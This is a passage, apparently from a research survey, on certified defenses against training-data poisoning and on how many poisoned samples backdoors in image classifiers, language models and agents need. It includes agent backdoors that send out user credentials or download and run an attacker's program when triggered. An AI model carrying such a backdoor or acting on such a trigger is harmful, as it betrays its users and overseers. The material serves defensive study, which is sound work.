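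This result calls for caution because it is inconsistent with the results closest to it. With 16 networks per partition instead of 32, the same method certified only 27.5% at the same budget. On GTSRB, going from 16 to 32 networks changed certified accuracy by less than half a percentage point at every listed budget. Averaging more networks reduces the random variation from training, but most of that reduction should already be present with 16. Until someone reproduces the large gain from using 32 networks, the figures for 16 are the safer guide. With 16 networks, the method still certified 44.8% of MNIST images against 500 changes, compared with 32.0% for Finite Aggregation.

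### Gains from better base models

Since a budget is the ceiling multiplied by the lead, a defender can also raise it by finding base models that learn more from less data. If a new base model is as accurate with 500 images as the old one was with 1,000, the defender can double the number of partitions and keep the same lead, which roughly doubles every budget.

Wang and colleagues tried this in their paper on the lethal dose conjecture, which holds that no defense can tolerate more poisoned samples than roughly the training set size divided by the number of clean samples the best learner needs. They improved the base models with data augmentation, which means training on automatically altered copies of each image, such as rotated or recolored ones. With stronger alterations, base models matched the old accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of it on GTSRB. When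 they raised the number of partitions accordingly, DPA tolerated about twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB, at similar certified accuracy.

That would raise the medians in the table above from 9 changes to about 18 for CIFAR-10 and from 20 to more than 60 for GTSRB. These are the largest gains against general poisoning that don't depend on a single odd result, and they don't reduce accuracy. They may not come from augmentation alone, because the improved base models were also trained with a lower learning rate, smaller batches and three to five times as many passes through the data. This hardly matters to a defender, since all of these are legitimate ways to get a better base model.

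A second experiment in the same paper suggests that the base model can matter more than the aggregation method. Jia and colleagues had proposed a certified nearest-neighbor defense, which classifies an image by the labels of the most similar training images and measures similarity with a fixed formula based on the directions of edges. In their evaluation, this defense tolerated far more poisoned samples than DPA where a low clean accuracy was acceptable. When Wang and colleagues gave DPA base models that used the same formula, its curve became similar to that of the nearest-neighbor defense. A fixed formula needs no training data, so an attacker can't poison it, and the base models have less to learn from their small partitions.

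### Label flips: larger budgets against a weaker attacker

A defender who can rule out some kinds of tampering can certify much larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised DPA, a variant for label flips, has a median certified budget of 25 flips with 50 partitions, 124 with 250 and 392 with 1,000. Its clean accuracy stays between 89% and 91%, whereas ordinary DPA's falls from 70% with 50 partitions to 45% with 1,000.

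The shared image features keep the base models accurate when labels are scarce. Even with 50 labels, five per class, a base model is right 76% of the time, compared with 23% for an ordinary base model with 50 labeled images. At 50 and 250 partitions, the median is at or just below the ceiling, which means the base models vote almost unanimously on at least half the test images.

Ordinary DPA's 9 changes cover only four flips, so the gap between the two versions, counted in flips, is 392 against four. GTSRB shows the same pattern, with a median of 176 flips at a clean accuracy of 95.8%. On MNIST, where ordinary DPA already does well, the gain is modest, from 509 changes to 645 flips.

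For an easy two-class problem, the certified budget can come close to the theoretical limit. Levine and Feizi used a specialized form of the method to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, with 13,007 training images. It classified 95.5% of test images correctly and certified every one of those predictions against 5,952 label flips, or 46% of the labels. The limit is half the labels, because once half are wrong they no longer show which digit is which.

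All of these budgets assume that every training image is genuine. The base models share features learned from the whole collection, so one inserted or altered image could affect all of them, and the proof would no longer hold. A hospital that has an outside contractor relabel its own scans might reasonably make this assumption, but a developer who collects images from the web can't, nor can anyone defending against a backdoor attacker who pastes a trigger into training images. The budget of 392 flips therefore can't replace the budget of 9 insertions, because the two apply to different attackers.

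### Small alterations: a benefit that fades quickly

A defender can also assume that the attacker changes each poisoned image only slightly. Earlier work used random noise to certify models against such changes, but capped the total change across the whole training set. Levine and Feizi note that, for two digits of MNIST, the largest of these certificates covered a distortion of only two pixels across 13,007 images.

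Rose and Oprea combine noise with bagging, so the noise only has to hide the few altered images in each subsample. They measure an alteration by its Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 on a 784-pixel MNIST image can turn one pixel from black to white or shift every pixel by 1/28 of its range.

On MNIST, limiting each alteration to a distance of 1 gave substantially larger certified budgets than plain bagging, which allows alterations of any size. With a limit of 2, the advantage almost disappeared, even though a distance of 2 is still a small change, equivalent to turning four pixels from black to white.

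A calculation with their formulas shows why the benefit fades so fast. Noise protects a prediction to the extent that it makes an altered image hard to tell from the original. Total variation distance measures how distinguishable the noisy versions are, from 0% if they are indistinguishable to 100% if they never overlap. At the noise level used for MNIST, a subsample with one altered image has a distance of 68% when the limit is 1, and 95% when it is 2. Plain bagging in effect assumes 100%, so at a limit of 2 the noise adds hardly any protection.

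Adding more noise to the images would hide larger alterations, but it also hides the digits. Plain bagging was always more accurate without poisoning, and Rose and Oprea conclude that against large alterations it is better to add no noise to the images. When the attacker could change both images and labels, adding random noise to the labels improved on plain bagging only for two-class problems, such as telling 1 from 7, where some certificates covered changes to 3.5% of the training set. With ten classes, label noise did more harm than good, because the label is the only information about the right answer that comes with each training image.

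### The cost on ImageNet

The datasets so far have at most 43 classes. Wang and Feizi measured how much accuracy DPA loses on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, at a resolution of 64 by 64 pixels. In the results below, top-1 accuracy counts only the model's first guess, while top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. The ceilings follow from the number of partitions.

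| Partitions | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Highest possible certified budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 52.53% | 76.57% | no DPA certificate |
| 3 | 35.92% | 60.40% | 1 |
| 4 | 32.06% | 56.45% | 2 |
| 7 | 25.96% | 49.20% | 3 |
| 9 | 23.57% | 45.62% | 4 |
| 16 | 18.29% | 38.11% | 8 |

With three partitions, accuracy falls by almost 17 points, and the certificate covers at most one inserted image out of 1.28 million, and only if the vote is unanimous. With 16 partitions, accuracy is about a third of the single network's, and no prediction can have a budget above 8 changes, equivalent to four altered images. That ensemble's certified accuracy starts at 18.3% and reaches zero by nine changes.

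Computing power isn't the obstacle, because Wang and Feizi made the base models narrower as their number grew. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single network, although classifying the 50,000 validation images took 78 seconds instead of 14. Nearly all of the lost accuracy comes from splitting the images rather than from narrowing the networks. A single network of the width used for four partitions reached 50.7% when trained on all the data, while the ensemble of four reached 32.1%.

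Voting recovers only part of the accuracy lost by splitting the training data. One base model trained on a sixteenth of the data was right 10.9% of the time, and voting raised that to 18.3%. Wang and Feizi conclude that the base models need decent accuracy, even though in theory many poor but varied models could make a good ensemble. Their rule of thumb for the number of partitions is the size of the training set divided by the number of samples one model needs to reach the target accuracy. A defender can estimate this by training just one model on a fraction of the data. For ImageNet at this resolution, a model trained on a third of the images was right 32.9% of the time, so a target near 50% allows fewer than three partitions.

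Accuracy falls less on coarser tasks. If a prediction counts as correct when the right class is among the top 100 guesses, accuracy falls from 97.0% for the single network to 92.7% with three partitions and 83.2% with 16. DPA could therefore be practical for a large dataset with a few broad categories, where each base model still has plenty of examples of every class.

Wang and Feizi wrote in 2023 that certified poisoning defenses were usually tested on MNIST, CIFAR and GTSRB, and that ImageNet, even at this reduced resolution, was a much larger test than those defenses had faced before. Three years later, Rose and Oprea ran their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two-class subsets of them, with 10,000 base models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The other recent work they survey extends certificates to more kinds of learning, including privacy-preserving training and graph neural networks,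 which learn from networks of linked items. The certified accuracy curves for DPA and its successors come from training sets of at most 60,000 small images. They don't cover full-resolution ImageNet, collections of many millions of images, or text.

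## What does a certificate for one prediction say about the whole model and about triggered inputs?

Certificates for single predictions give a conservative lower bound on a model's accuracy after poisoning, but they do not bound its behavior on triggered inputs. Each point on a certified accuracy curve counts predictions on unmodified test images. A defender needs further calculations to find out how many of those predictions a single poisoned training set could change at once, or what happens when the attacker also alters the image.

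### Guarantees for one input, a test set and a distribution

Published guarantees against poisoning bound three different quantities.

| Guarantee | Quantity it bounds | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | The number of training-set changes needed to alter the prediction | One exact input |
| Collective | The number of predictions that one poisoned training set can change | A fixed test set |
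| Distributional | Average accuracy after poisoning | Future inputs from an assumed distribution |

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) provides an early distributional guarantee. According to Wang and colleagues, it is a lower bound on test accuracy that holds with high probability if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the clean training data. Triggered inputs break that condition because the attacker has altered them. A backdoor could therefore still work on every triggered input, even in a model with a guaranteed average accuracy of 95%.

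Some guarantees of overall accuracy come from privacy research. Rose and Oprea trace one line of work to a 2019 paper by Ma, Zhu and Hsu, which uses differentially private training to limit how much any one sample can influence the trained model. Later work extended the approach to individual predictions.

A collective certificate shows how many predictions poisoning cannot change, but not which ones. It suits a defender who cares about total damage, such as a company that sorts millions of photographs. Someone who depends on the diagnosis from one scan needs a certificate for that prediction.

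### One poisoned training set against a whole test set

The usual certified accuracy curve lets the attacker spend the full budget afresh on every test input. Let *c*(*D*′, *x*) be 1 if a model trained on *D*′ classifies input *x* correctly, and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker can choose any training set *D*′ within the budget. The curve is a lower bound on

average over *x* of [ minimum over *D*′ of *c*(*D*′, *x*) ]

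while the accuracy that remains after a real attack is at least

minimum over *D*′ of [ average over *x* of *c*(*D*′, *x*) ]

In the upper expression, the minimum is inside the average, so the worst training set is chosen separately for each input. With 10,000 test images and a budget of 10, that could mean 10,000 different poisoned training sets, but a deployed model has only one. The upper expression never exceeds the lower, so the curve is also a valid lower bound on accuracy after a real attack.

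The same inequality holds for an average over all future inputs, so a curve measured on randomly drawn test images also gives a guarantee for the whole input distribution, apart from a sampling error of about one percentage point for 10,000 images. A guarantee on the average can't certify any single prediction, however.

Papers use "certified accuracy" in different senses, so two papers can correctly report different values for the same ensemble. Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use it for the minimum accuracy under one attack. Wang and colleagues call the share of individually certified inputs the "certified fraction".

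Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two test inputs. The attacker's budget is enough to flip the prediction on either input but not on both at once. Neither prediction has a certificate at that budget, so the certified share is 0%, yet accuracy can't fall below 50%. A DPA ensemble of four base models can produce this situation with two photographs of cats:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Ensemble |
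|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | Cat | Cat | Dog | Bird | Cat |
| Photograph 2 | Dog | Bird | Cat | Cat | Cat |

Suppose "cat" comes first in the list of classes and therefore wins ties. An attacker who inserts one image can control one base model. If that is model A, the attacker can change its vote on photograph 1 from "cat" to "dog", and the ensemble then answers "dog" by two votes to one. On photograph 2, model A didn't vote "cat", so the attacker can at most add its vote to model B's vote for "bird", and "cat" wins the resulting tie. Controlling model B can also flip only photograph 1, while controlling model C or D can flip only photograph 2. Both photographs have a certified budget of zero, but no single insertion can make the ensemble wrong about both.

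Chen and colleagues give a similar example with three inputs and three base models, in which a different base model is wrong about each input. An attacker who controls one base model can change any one of the three predictions, or two at once, but not all three.

### How much the single-prediction count overstates the damage

For a budget of one change, Wang and colleagues computed both quantities for the same ensembles. The table gives their results for DPA.

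| Dataset and number of base models | Accuracy without poisoning | Certified one input at a time | Guaranteed against one poisoned training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 95.75% | 95.71% | 95.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 70.15% | 67.85% | 68.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 55.84% | 54.82% | 55.19% |
| GTSRB, 50 | 88.80% | 87.61% | 87.99% |
| GTSRB, 100 | 55.56% | 53.26% | 53.96% |

With the Finite Aggregation ensembles included, the last two columns differed by zero to 0.96 percentage points. That difference is small as a share of the test set but large relative to the possible damage. With 50 base models on CIFAR-10, 230 of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified but had no certificate at a budget of one. Any single change to the training set could overturn at most 136 of them, so the single-prediction count was about 70% higher than the bound on the total damage. On MNIST, only four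 correctly classified images lacked a certificate, and the bound does not rule out one change overturning all four.

Extending this calculation to larger budgets takes a lot of compute because the defender has to check the whole test set for every combination of partitions that the attacker might poison. For DPA with 50 partitions, there are 50 combinations at a budget of one and more than 10 billion at a budget of 10.

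Chen and colleagues use an optimization program instead of listing every combination of base models the attacker could control. Each base model has a variable that equals 1 if the attacker controls that model and 0 otherwise, and the budget limits how many variables can equal 1. The solver searches for the combination that changes the most predictions. If it stops early, it still returns an upper limit on the number of changed predictions, which is a valid but looser certificate.

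The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The solver found the exact answer within about 100 seconds for two small two-class datasets. It could not find exact answers for CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, within the limit of two seconds per test input, or up to about five and a half hours for 10,000 inputs.

Chen and colleagues therefore also split the test set into smaller groups, find the worst attack on each group and add up the damage. This lets the attacker use a different poisoned training set for each group, so the total is an upper bound on the damage. Groups of one input reproduce the usual curve, and a single group of the whole test set gives the exact collective answer. For a fixed group size, computing time grows linearly with the number of test inputs.

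The next table compares the two counts for their hash-based ensembles. In these settings, the base models train on separate parts of the data, as in DPA. The collective figures for the image datasets use groups. The collective figure for Electricity, a dataset about whether power prices rise or fall, is exact.

| Dataset and number of base models | Changes | Certified one input at a time | Collective guarantee |
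|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 5 | 58.6% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 10 | 47.1% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 20 | 30.1% | 33.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 50 | 10 | 82.5% | 83.9% |
| Electricity, 20 | 5 | 73.6% | 74.6% |

For CIFAR-10 with 50 base models and 10 changes, treating the whole test set as one group guaranteed 48.5% accuracy within the time limit, compared with 51.1% for smaller groups. The guarantee rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing time.

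Collective certificates help least against large attacks. On the Electricity dataset, 142 of the 10,000 predictions were vulnerable to one change when each was considered separately, but a single attack of that size could alter at most 85 of them, which is 40% fewer. At 10 changes, enough to control half the base models, the two counts were almost equal at 7,403 and 7,395. Chen and colleagues explain that the number of possible attacks grows very quickly with the budget, so one of them is likely to affect most of the vulnerable predictions at once.

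A collective certificate changes certified accuracy by a few points, but it can't extend the range of budgets, because the limit of half the base models applies to it as well as to certificates for single predictions.

### Reading a certificate from a poisoned training set

Researchers usually compute certified budgets from a benchmark training set they assume is clean, so the budget describes changes an attacker could make to that set. The same theorem applies if a deployer has only a training set that someone has already poisoned.

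The DPA theorem holds for any training set, and the number of insertions and removals between two sets is the same in both directions. A deployer can therefore train an ensemble on data that may be poisoned and compute a certified budget of *r* for an input, without knowing which samples are poisoned. If an attacker made no more than *r* changes, the prediction is the same as the one the clean data would have produced for that exact input.

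Poison can reduce the budget that the deployer computes. Take the earlier ensemble of 50 base models, in which the clean data gives 36 votes for "cat" and 10 for "dog", and "cat" comes first in the list. If each poisoned sample turns one cat vote into a dog vote, the deployer sees the following:

| Poisoned samples | Cat | Dog | Prediction | Budget computed from the poisoned set | Does it cover the poison? |
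|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 10 | Cat | 13 | Yes |
| 5 | 31 | 15 | Cat | 8 | Yes |
| 6 | 30 | 16 | Cat | 7 | Yes |
| 7 | 29 | 17 | Cat | 6 | No |
| 10 | 26 | 20 | Cat | 3 | No |
| 20 | 16 | 30 | Dog | 6 | No |

The prediction stays the same with up to 13 poisoned samples, but someone who has only the poisoned set can confirm this for at most six in this example, because the budget is calculated from the lead, which the poison has reduced. With ten poisoned samples the answer is still "cat", but the certificate no longer proves that it matches the answer from clean data.

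With 20 poisoned samples, the ensemble wrongly predicts "dog" with a certified budget of six. This can happen because the certificate applies only if the clean training set is within six changes of the poisoned one. An attacker who exceeds the budget can cause a wrong prediction that is itself certified, so a large certified budget is not evidence that the training set is clean.

When a certificate is computed from the poisoned set, insertions and deletions swap roles, which matters for defenses that treat them differently. If the attacker only inserted samples, deleting those samples gives the clean set. A deployer who uses the bagging defense of Jia and colleagues on the poisoned data would therefore need the defense's budget for deletions.

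### What a trigger changes

Call the clean training set *D*, the poisoned one *D*′, the original input *x* and its triggered version *x*′. Full protection against a backdoor requires the poisoned model's answer on the triggered input to equal the clean model's answer on the original:

*f*(*D*′, *x*′) = *f*(*D*, *x*)

Here *f*(*D*, *x*) is the prediction for *x* after training on *D*. A DPA certificate computed on the triggered input proves only that

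*f*(*D*′, *x*′) = *f*(*D*, *x*′)

The missing step is *f*(*D*, *x*′) = *f*(*D*, *x*), which means that the trigger alone wouldn't change the clean model's prediction. Suppose the trigger is a black square that covers a cat's face, and even an ensemble trained on clean data classifies the image as a dog. The certificate correctly shows that the poisoned ensemble also predicts "dog", but it doesn't prove that either prediction is right.

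An attacker may also choose a trigger that misleads clean models. An attack that alters only the test input is called an evasion attack. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) states that DPA can't defend against backdoors because it doesn't cover changes to the test input. DPA indeed can't guarantee protection against every trigger, but its certificate on a triggered input still has some value. If a clean ensemble would recognize the cat despite the square, a certificate large enough to cover the poisoning shows that the poison didn't make the backdoor work on that photograph.

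A certified accuracy curve measured on clean test images can't bound the attack success rate, because it doesn't include certificates for triggered images. A triggered image is a different input, with its own votes and budget. Suppose the clean ensemble votes 36 to 10 for "cat" on the original photograph but only 25 to 21 once the trigger square covers part of the animal. The original has a certified budget of 13 and the triggered version a budget of 2. The photograph therefore counts as safe against ten changes to the training set, although three may be enough to change the prediction for its triggered version to "dog". Certified accuracy and attack success rate can thus both be high at the same attack budget.

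A defender who knows the trigger can compute an upper bound on the attack success rate by training on clean data, adding the trigger to every test image and calculating the images' certified budgets. An attack of size *r* can't succeed on an image whose certified budget is at least *r* and whose predicted class isn't the attacker's target. The share of images that remain is the upper bound. A collective certificate on the triggered images could lower it, because one poisoned training set has to produce all the successes. However, the result would apply only to that trigger, and defenders rarely know the trigger in advance.

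### PECAN: certifying each vote against the trigger

A joint certificate covers unknown triggers by assuming limits on both what the attacker can do to the training set and how far a trigger can alter the input. PECAN does this by adding a step to DPA that tries to prove, for every base model, that no permitted trigger could change that model's vote. It uses existing tools for certifying models against evasion attacks, such as CROWN-IBP, which calculates limits on a network's scores over all permitted versions of the input.

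Some votes remain unproven, either because a trigger really could change them or because the limits are too loose. PECAN treats these base models as abstaining, and its certificate assumes the worst about them. Let *N*₁ be the number of proven votes for the winning class, *N*₂ the number for the runner-up and *N*₃ the number of abstentions. The certified budget is

*r* = ⌊(*N*₁ − *N*₂ − *N*₃ − *t*) / 2⌋

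where *t* is the same adjustment for ties as in DPA. In the example with 36 votes for "cat" and 10 for "dog", suppose that six of the cat votes remain unproven and all the other votes are proven. Then *N*₁ is 30, *N*₂ is 10 and *N*₃ is 6, so the budget falls from 13 to 7. Each unproven cat vote reduces it by one, exactly as a poisoned sample aimed at that base model would. If the expression inside the brackets is negative, PECAN gives no certificate at all, even for a clean training set.

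Like DPA's guarantee, this one also holds when it is computed from poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues prove that a defender who has only the poisoned training set and the triggered input can use the same formula. If both are within the stated limits, the prediction is the one the clean data would have given for the original input.

Zhang and colleagues compared PECAN with BagFlip, an earlier joint defense by some of the same researchers. BagFlip trains base models on random subsamples and randomly changes some feature values and labels. In this comparison, the trigger could change only one feature, which in an image is one pixel value. PECAN certified considerably more predictions than BagFlip on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMBER, a malware-detection dataset with 600,000 training examples. BagFlip had meaningful results only on MNIST, because the noise it needs was too much for the other two datasets.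 BagFlip also took hours to compute a certificate, compared with seconds for PECAN.

As in DPA, a PECAN certificate can cover at most half as many training-set changes as there are partitions. With 3,000 partitions on MNIST, the setting that matched BagFlip's accuracy without poisoning, the limit is 1,500 changes, equivalent to 750 altered images or 1.25% of the training set. With 400 partitions on EMBER, the limit is equivalent to 100 altered examples, or 0.017% of the training set.

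Zhang and colleagues also tested PECAN against two known backdoor attacks. It reduced the average attack success rate from 90.24% to 0.67% for an attack that adds a patch to images, and from 66.37% to 2.19% for one that makes malicious software pass as harmless. They counted a wrong answer as a successful attack only if its certificate was large enough for the assumed amount of poison, and treated inputs with smaller certificates as abstentions. The low success rates are useful to a deployer who can send uncertain cases to a person, but they don't mean that PECAN classified nearly all triggered inputs correctly.

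### Noise as protection against small triggers

The other joint defenses use randomized smoothing, with noise in both the training data and the test input. RAB, by Weber and colleagues, adds noise to the whole training set, whereas Rose and Oprea's method also takes subsamples. Rose and Oprea's framework can reproduce BagFlip's certificates exactly.

| Defense | Permitted changes to the training set | Permitted trigger | Type of guarantee |
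|---|---|---|---|
| BagFlip | Altered samples, with a limit on changed values in each | A limited number of changed values | Holds with a stated confidence |
| PECAN | Any insertion, removal or alteration | Any change that the evasion tool covers | Certain |
| RAB | A limited total distance across all samples | A limited distance | Holds with a stated confidence |
| Rose and Oprea | Altered samples, with a limit on the distance of each | A limited distance | Holds with a stated confidence |

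Rose and Oprea tested their method and RAB on the MNIST digits 1 and 7. The attacker could alter images but not labels, and could move each poisoned image and the test image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1. Their method certified more than 45% of test images with 2% of the training set poisoned. RAB gave no useful certificates once more than 0.5% was poisoned.

The difference comes from the number of altered images the noise must hide. If each altered image and the trigger can move by a distance of 1, then *s* altered images and the trigger together move the data by √(*s* + 1). Two percent of the 13,007 training images is 260, so RAB's noise must hide a distance of about 16. A random subsample of 100 images would contain about two altered ones, giving a distance of about 1.7. Because the noise must grow in proportion to the distance, RAB would need roughly nine times as much noise for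 similar protection, which would make the digits unrecognizable.

Forty-five percent is still a weak guarantee for a task with two classes. A useless classifier that always answered "1" would be right about half the time, and no amount of poison could change its answers, so its worst-case accuracy would be slightly higher than the guaranteed 45%.

The limit on the trigger is also small. Turning a three-by-three block of pixels from black to white already gives a distance of 3, so the certificate doesn't cover many of the visible patches used in backdoor experiments. For CIFAR-10, Rose and Oprea used an even smaller limit of 0.5.

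Some defenders only need to know whether a finished model contains a backdoor. CBD, a certified detector, checks a trained classifier using a small set of clean validation data. Zhang and colleagues, who describe CBD, consider detection easier because the detector doesn't have to produce correct predictions from poisoned training data. A detector's guarantee covers whether it recognizes a backdoored model, so it gives no certified budget for any individual prediction.

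## How many poisoned samples do backdoor attacks need?

Researchers have planted backdoors in undefended language models with as few as 20 poisoned samples, and have used about 500,000 for a harder attack. The number needed depends mostly on the behavior the attacker wants, the training settings and the definition of success. For simple behaviors, it hardly depends on the size of the training set, although earlier researchers had assumed attackers need to poison a fixed share of the data.

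### History: budgets as a share of the data

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) traces backdoor attacks to a 2017 paper by Gu and colleagues. Xinyun Chen and colleagues published another early attack that year. Researchers came to describe the attacker as controlling a fraction of the training set, which can be small for an image classifier. Wang and Feizi later planted a backdoor in an ImageNet classifier with 128 poisoned images, 0.01% of the training set.

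For models that learn from the web, how much of the data an outsider can alter also matters. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. Through Wikipedia alone, the attacker could then poison about 8 billion tokens, or 0.27%, of Dolma, a public collection of three trillion tokens for training language models.

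In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues showed that poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough to plant several kinds of backdoor during pretraining, the main training phase of a language model. They trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so 0.1% was always the same number of tokens, and their results couldn't show whether the share or the count mattered. A few studies of fine-tuning reported counts. In 2023, for example, Wan and colleagues needed as few as 100 poisoned samples to make a language model treat phrases of their choice as negative.

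### 250 documents, whatever the size of the training set

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data by holding the number fixed while the training set grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained one model with each of three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

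The gibberish backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and with 500, but 100 documents were never enough. In the successful runs, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, above the cutoff of 50. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens, or about one token in 620,000. In the smallest training set, which had 6 billion tokens, their share was 43 times as large.

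These results are consistent with a moderate increase in the required number of poisoned documents, or with none. Since 100 documents failed with 6 billion training tokens and 250 succeeded with 260 billion, the required number grew by less than a factor of 2.5 while the training set grew 43-fold. If the attacker had needed a fixed share of the training data, the number would also have grown 43-fold.

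A constant count could result from two opposite effects. More clean text may dilute the poison, but larger models can learn from fewer examples, and in the main comparison the models and their training sets grew together. The extra runs used half or twice the usual amount of text for the same model size, and 250 documents still worked every time, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

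In experiments that needed less compute, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open family of language models. The poison taught the model to switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poison's share of the new data from 0.1% to 5%, and the ASR again followed the number of poisoned samples the model had seen.

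They also poisoned copies of Pythia saved at three points in its original training, the last of which had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first. All three copies reached a high ASR after about four fully poisoned batches, or roughly 4,100 samples at 1,024 per batch. The count was again insensitive to the amount of clean text, but it was far higher than 250. The backdoor behavior was different, and packing poisoned samples densely into batches also raises the count. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps that include poison, and a fully poisoned batch still provides only one.

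### Fine-tuning: the learning rate matters more than the clean data

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, so the same number of poisoned samples makes up a larger share. Souly and colleagues planted the same language switch in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set but only 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. Because of the cost, the researchers ran most settings only once with the largest set, so they could have missed a small increase in the number of samples required.

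The amount of clean data also made little difference for a more dangerous backdoor, in which the trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. This was true of both GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned samples than Llama, but the researchers couldn't determine why because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

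The learning rate, which the developer sets and which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, had a much clearer effect than the size of the training set. With 1,000 training examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned samples needed for an ASR above 80% from 20 to 90, a factor of 4.5. A hundredfold increase in the training set left the number within the same range.

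The constant count also depends on the poison being spread at random through the data. In one experiment on Llama, 20 poisoned samples planted the backdoor when they came at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end, where 100 were enough. The attack needed fewer samples at the end when the model had first trained on 1,000 clean examples rather than 10,000, so in this case the amount of clean data did matter. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

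They also searched automatically for formulas that predict the ASR from the number of poisoned samples *b* and the size of the training set *n*. For the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo, the search returned

ASR = (2/*n*)<sup>0.9<sup>*b*</sup></sup>

Under this formula, the required *b* grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds about five poisoned samples, and going from there to a billion adds about six more. The formula's exact values are less reliable than its general shape. It predicts an ASR of 80% with 32 to 37 poisoned samples, which is fewer than the experiments needed. The researchers also warn that small changes to the data can lead to a different formula. For the Pythia experiments, the search found a formula that doesn't contain *n*.

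### How long a backdoor lasts

Training on clean data after the poisoning can weaken a backdoor. In Pythia, the ASR for the language switch declined slowly over at least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining. Every version started with an almost perfect ASR, but the speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data. In Llama, when all the poison came at the beginning of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples reduced the ASR to nearly zero.

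Training that directly targets the planted behavior weakens a backdoor faster. To imitate safety training, Souly and colleagues taught backdoored models to answer German questions in English. One hundred such examples brought the attack success rate for GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, and 2,000 brought the rate for Pythia close to zero. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't target it so precisely.

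The budget of 250 documents comes from tests on models that had just finished pretraining. Developers normally follow this with post-training, which turns the model into a useful assistant and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. The researchers didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives post-training, so an attacker may need more than 250 documents for the backdoor to work in a finished product.

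### Harder behaviors: backdoors in agents

Writing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviors. Two papers from autumn 2026 study backdoors in agents, language models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that do what the user asks but also send the user's credentials to an attacker when the trigger is present. To find out how much poison this takes, they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and benign examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the ASR was at least 90%.

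No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when 750 examples would have been almost half of the training set. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. It showed no steady trend with the poison's share of the data, which supports the finding that the count matters more. This test is weaker than the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments because the amount of benign data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in those experiments. This backdoor also needed more than ten times as many poisoned examples as the language switch. Its more complicated behavior probably explains part of the difference, but the model, the training settings and the required ASR also differed.

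Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. With one combination of poisoned and benign data, four runs that differed only in their random seed had ASRs from 23% to 99.7%. Their training errors were almost identical, so the developer would have seen no sign of the difference. An attack with a budget of 1,000 examples therefore often works, but it can fail in another run.

The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber benign ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models showed the malicious behavior on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. The attacker in this scenario trains and publishes the model, so they can use any number of poisoned examples. The threshold therefore measures how many examples the model needs to learn the behavior, rather than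 how many an outsider could slip into someone else's data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied an attacker with far less control, who could only add text to the pretraining data. The planted behavior was to run a command that downloads and starts the attacker's program. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Each model then went through three stages of clean post-training: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

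They compared two kinds of trigger, ordinary text that can occur naturally in a user's request and a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. Because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, they generated 32 responses to each test prompt and recorded whether at least one contained the malicious command. The table gives averages over three training runs of the largest model after all post-training, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

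| Trigger | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 92.7% (87.9% to 96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2% to 61.8%) |
| Rare string | 10.5% (3.8% to 20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2% to 4.0%) |

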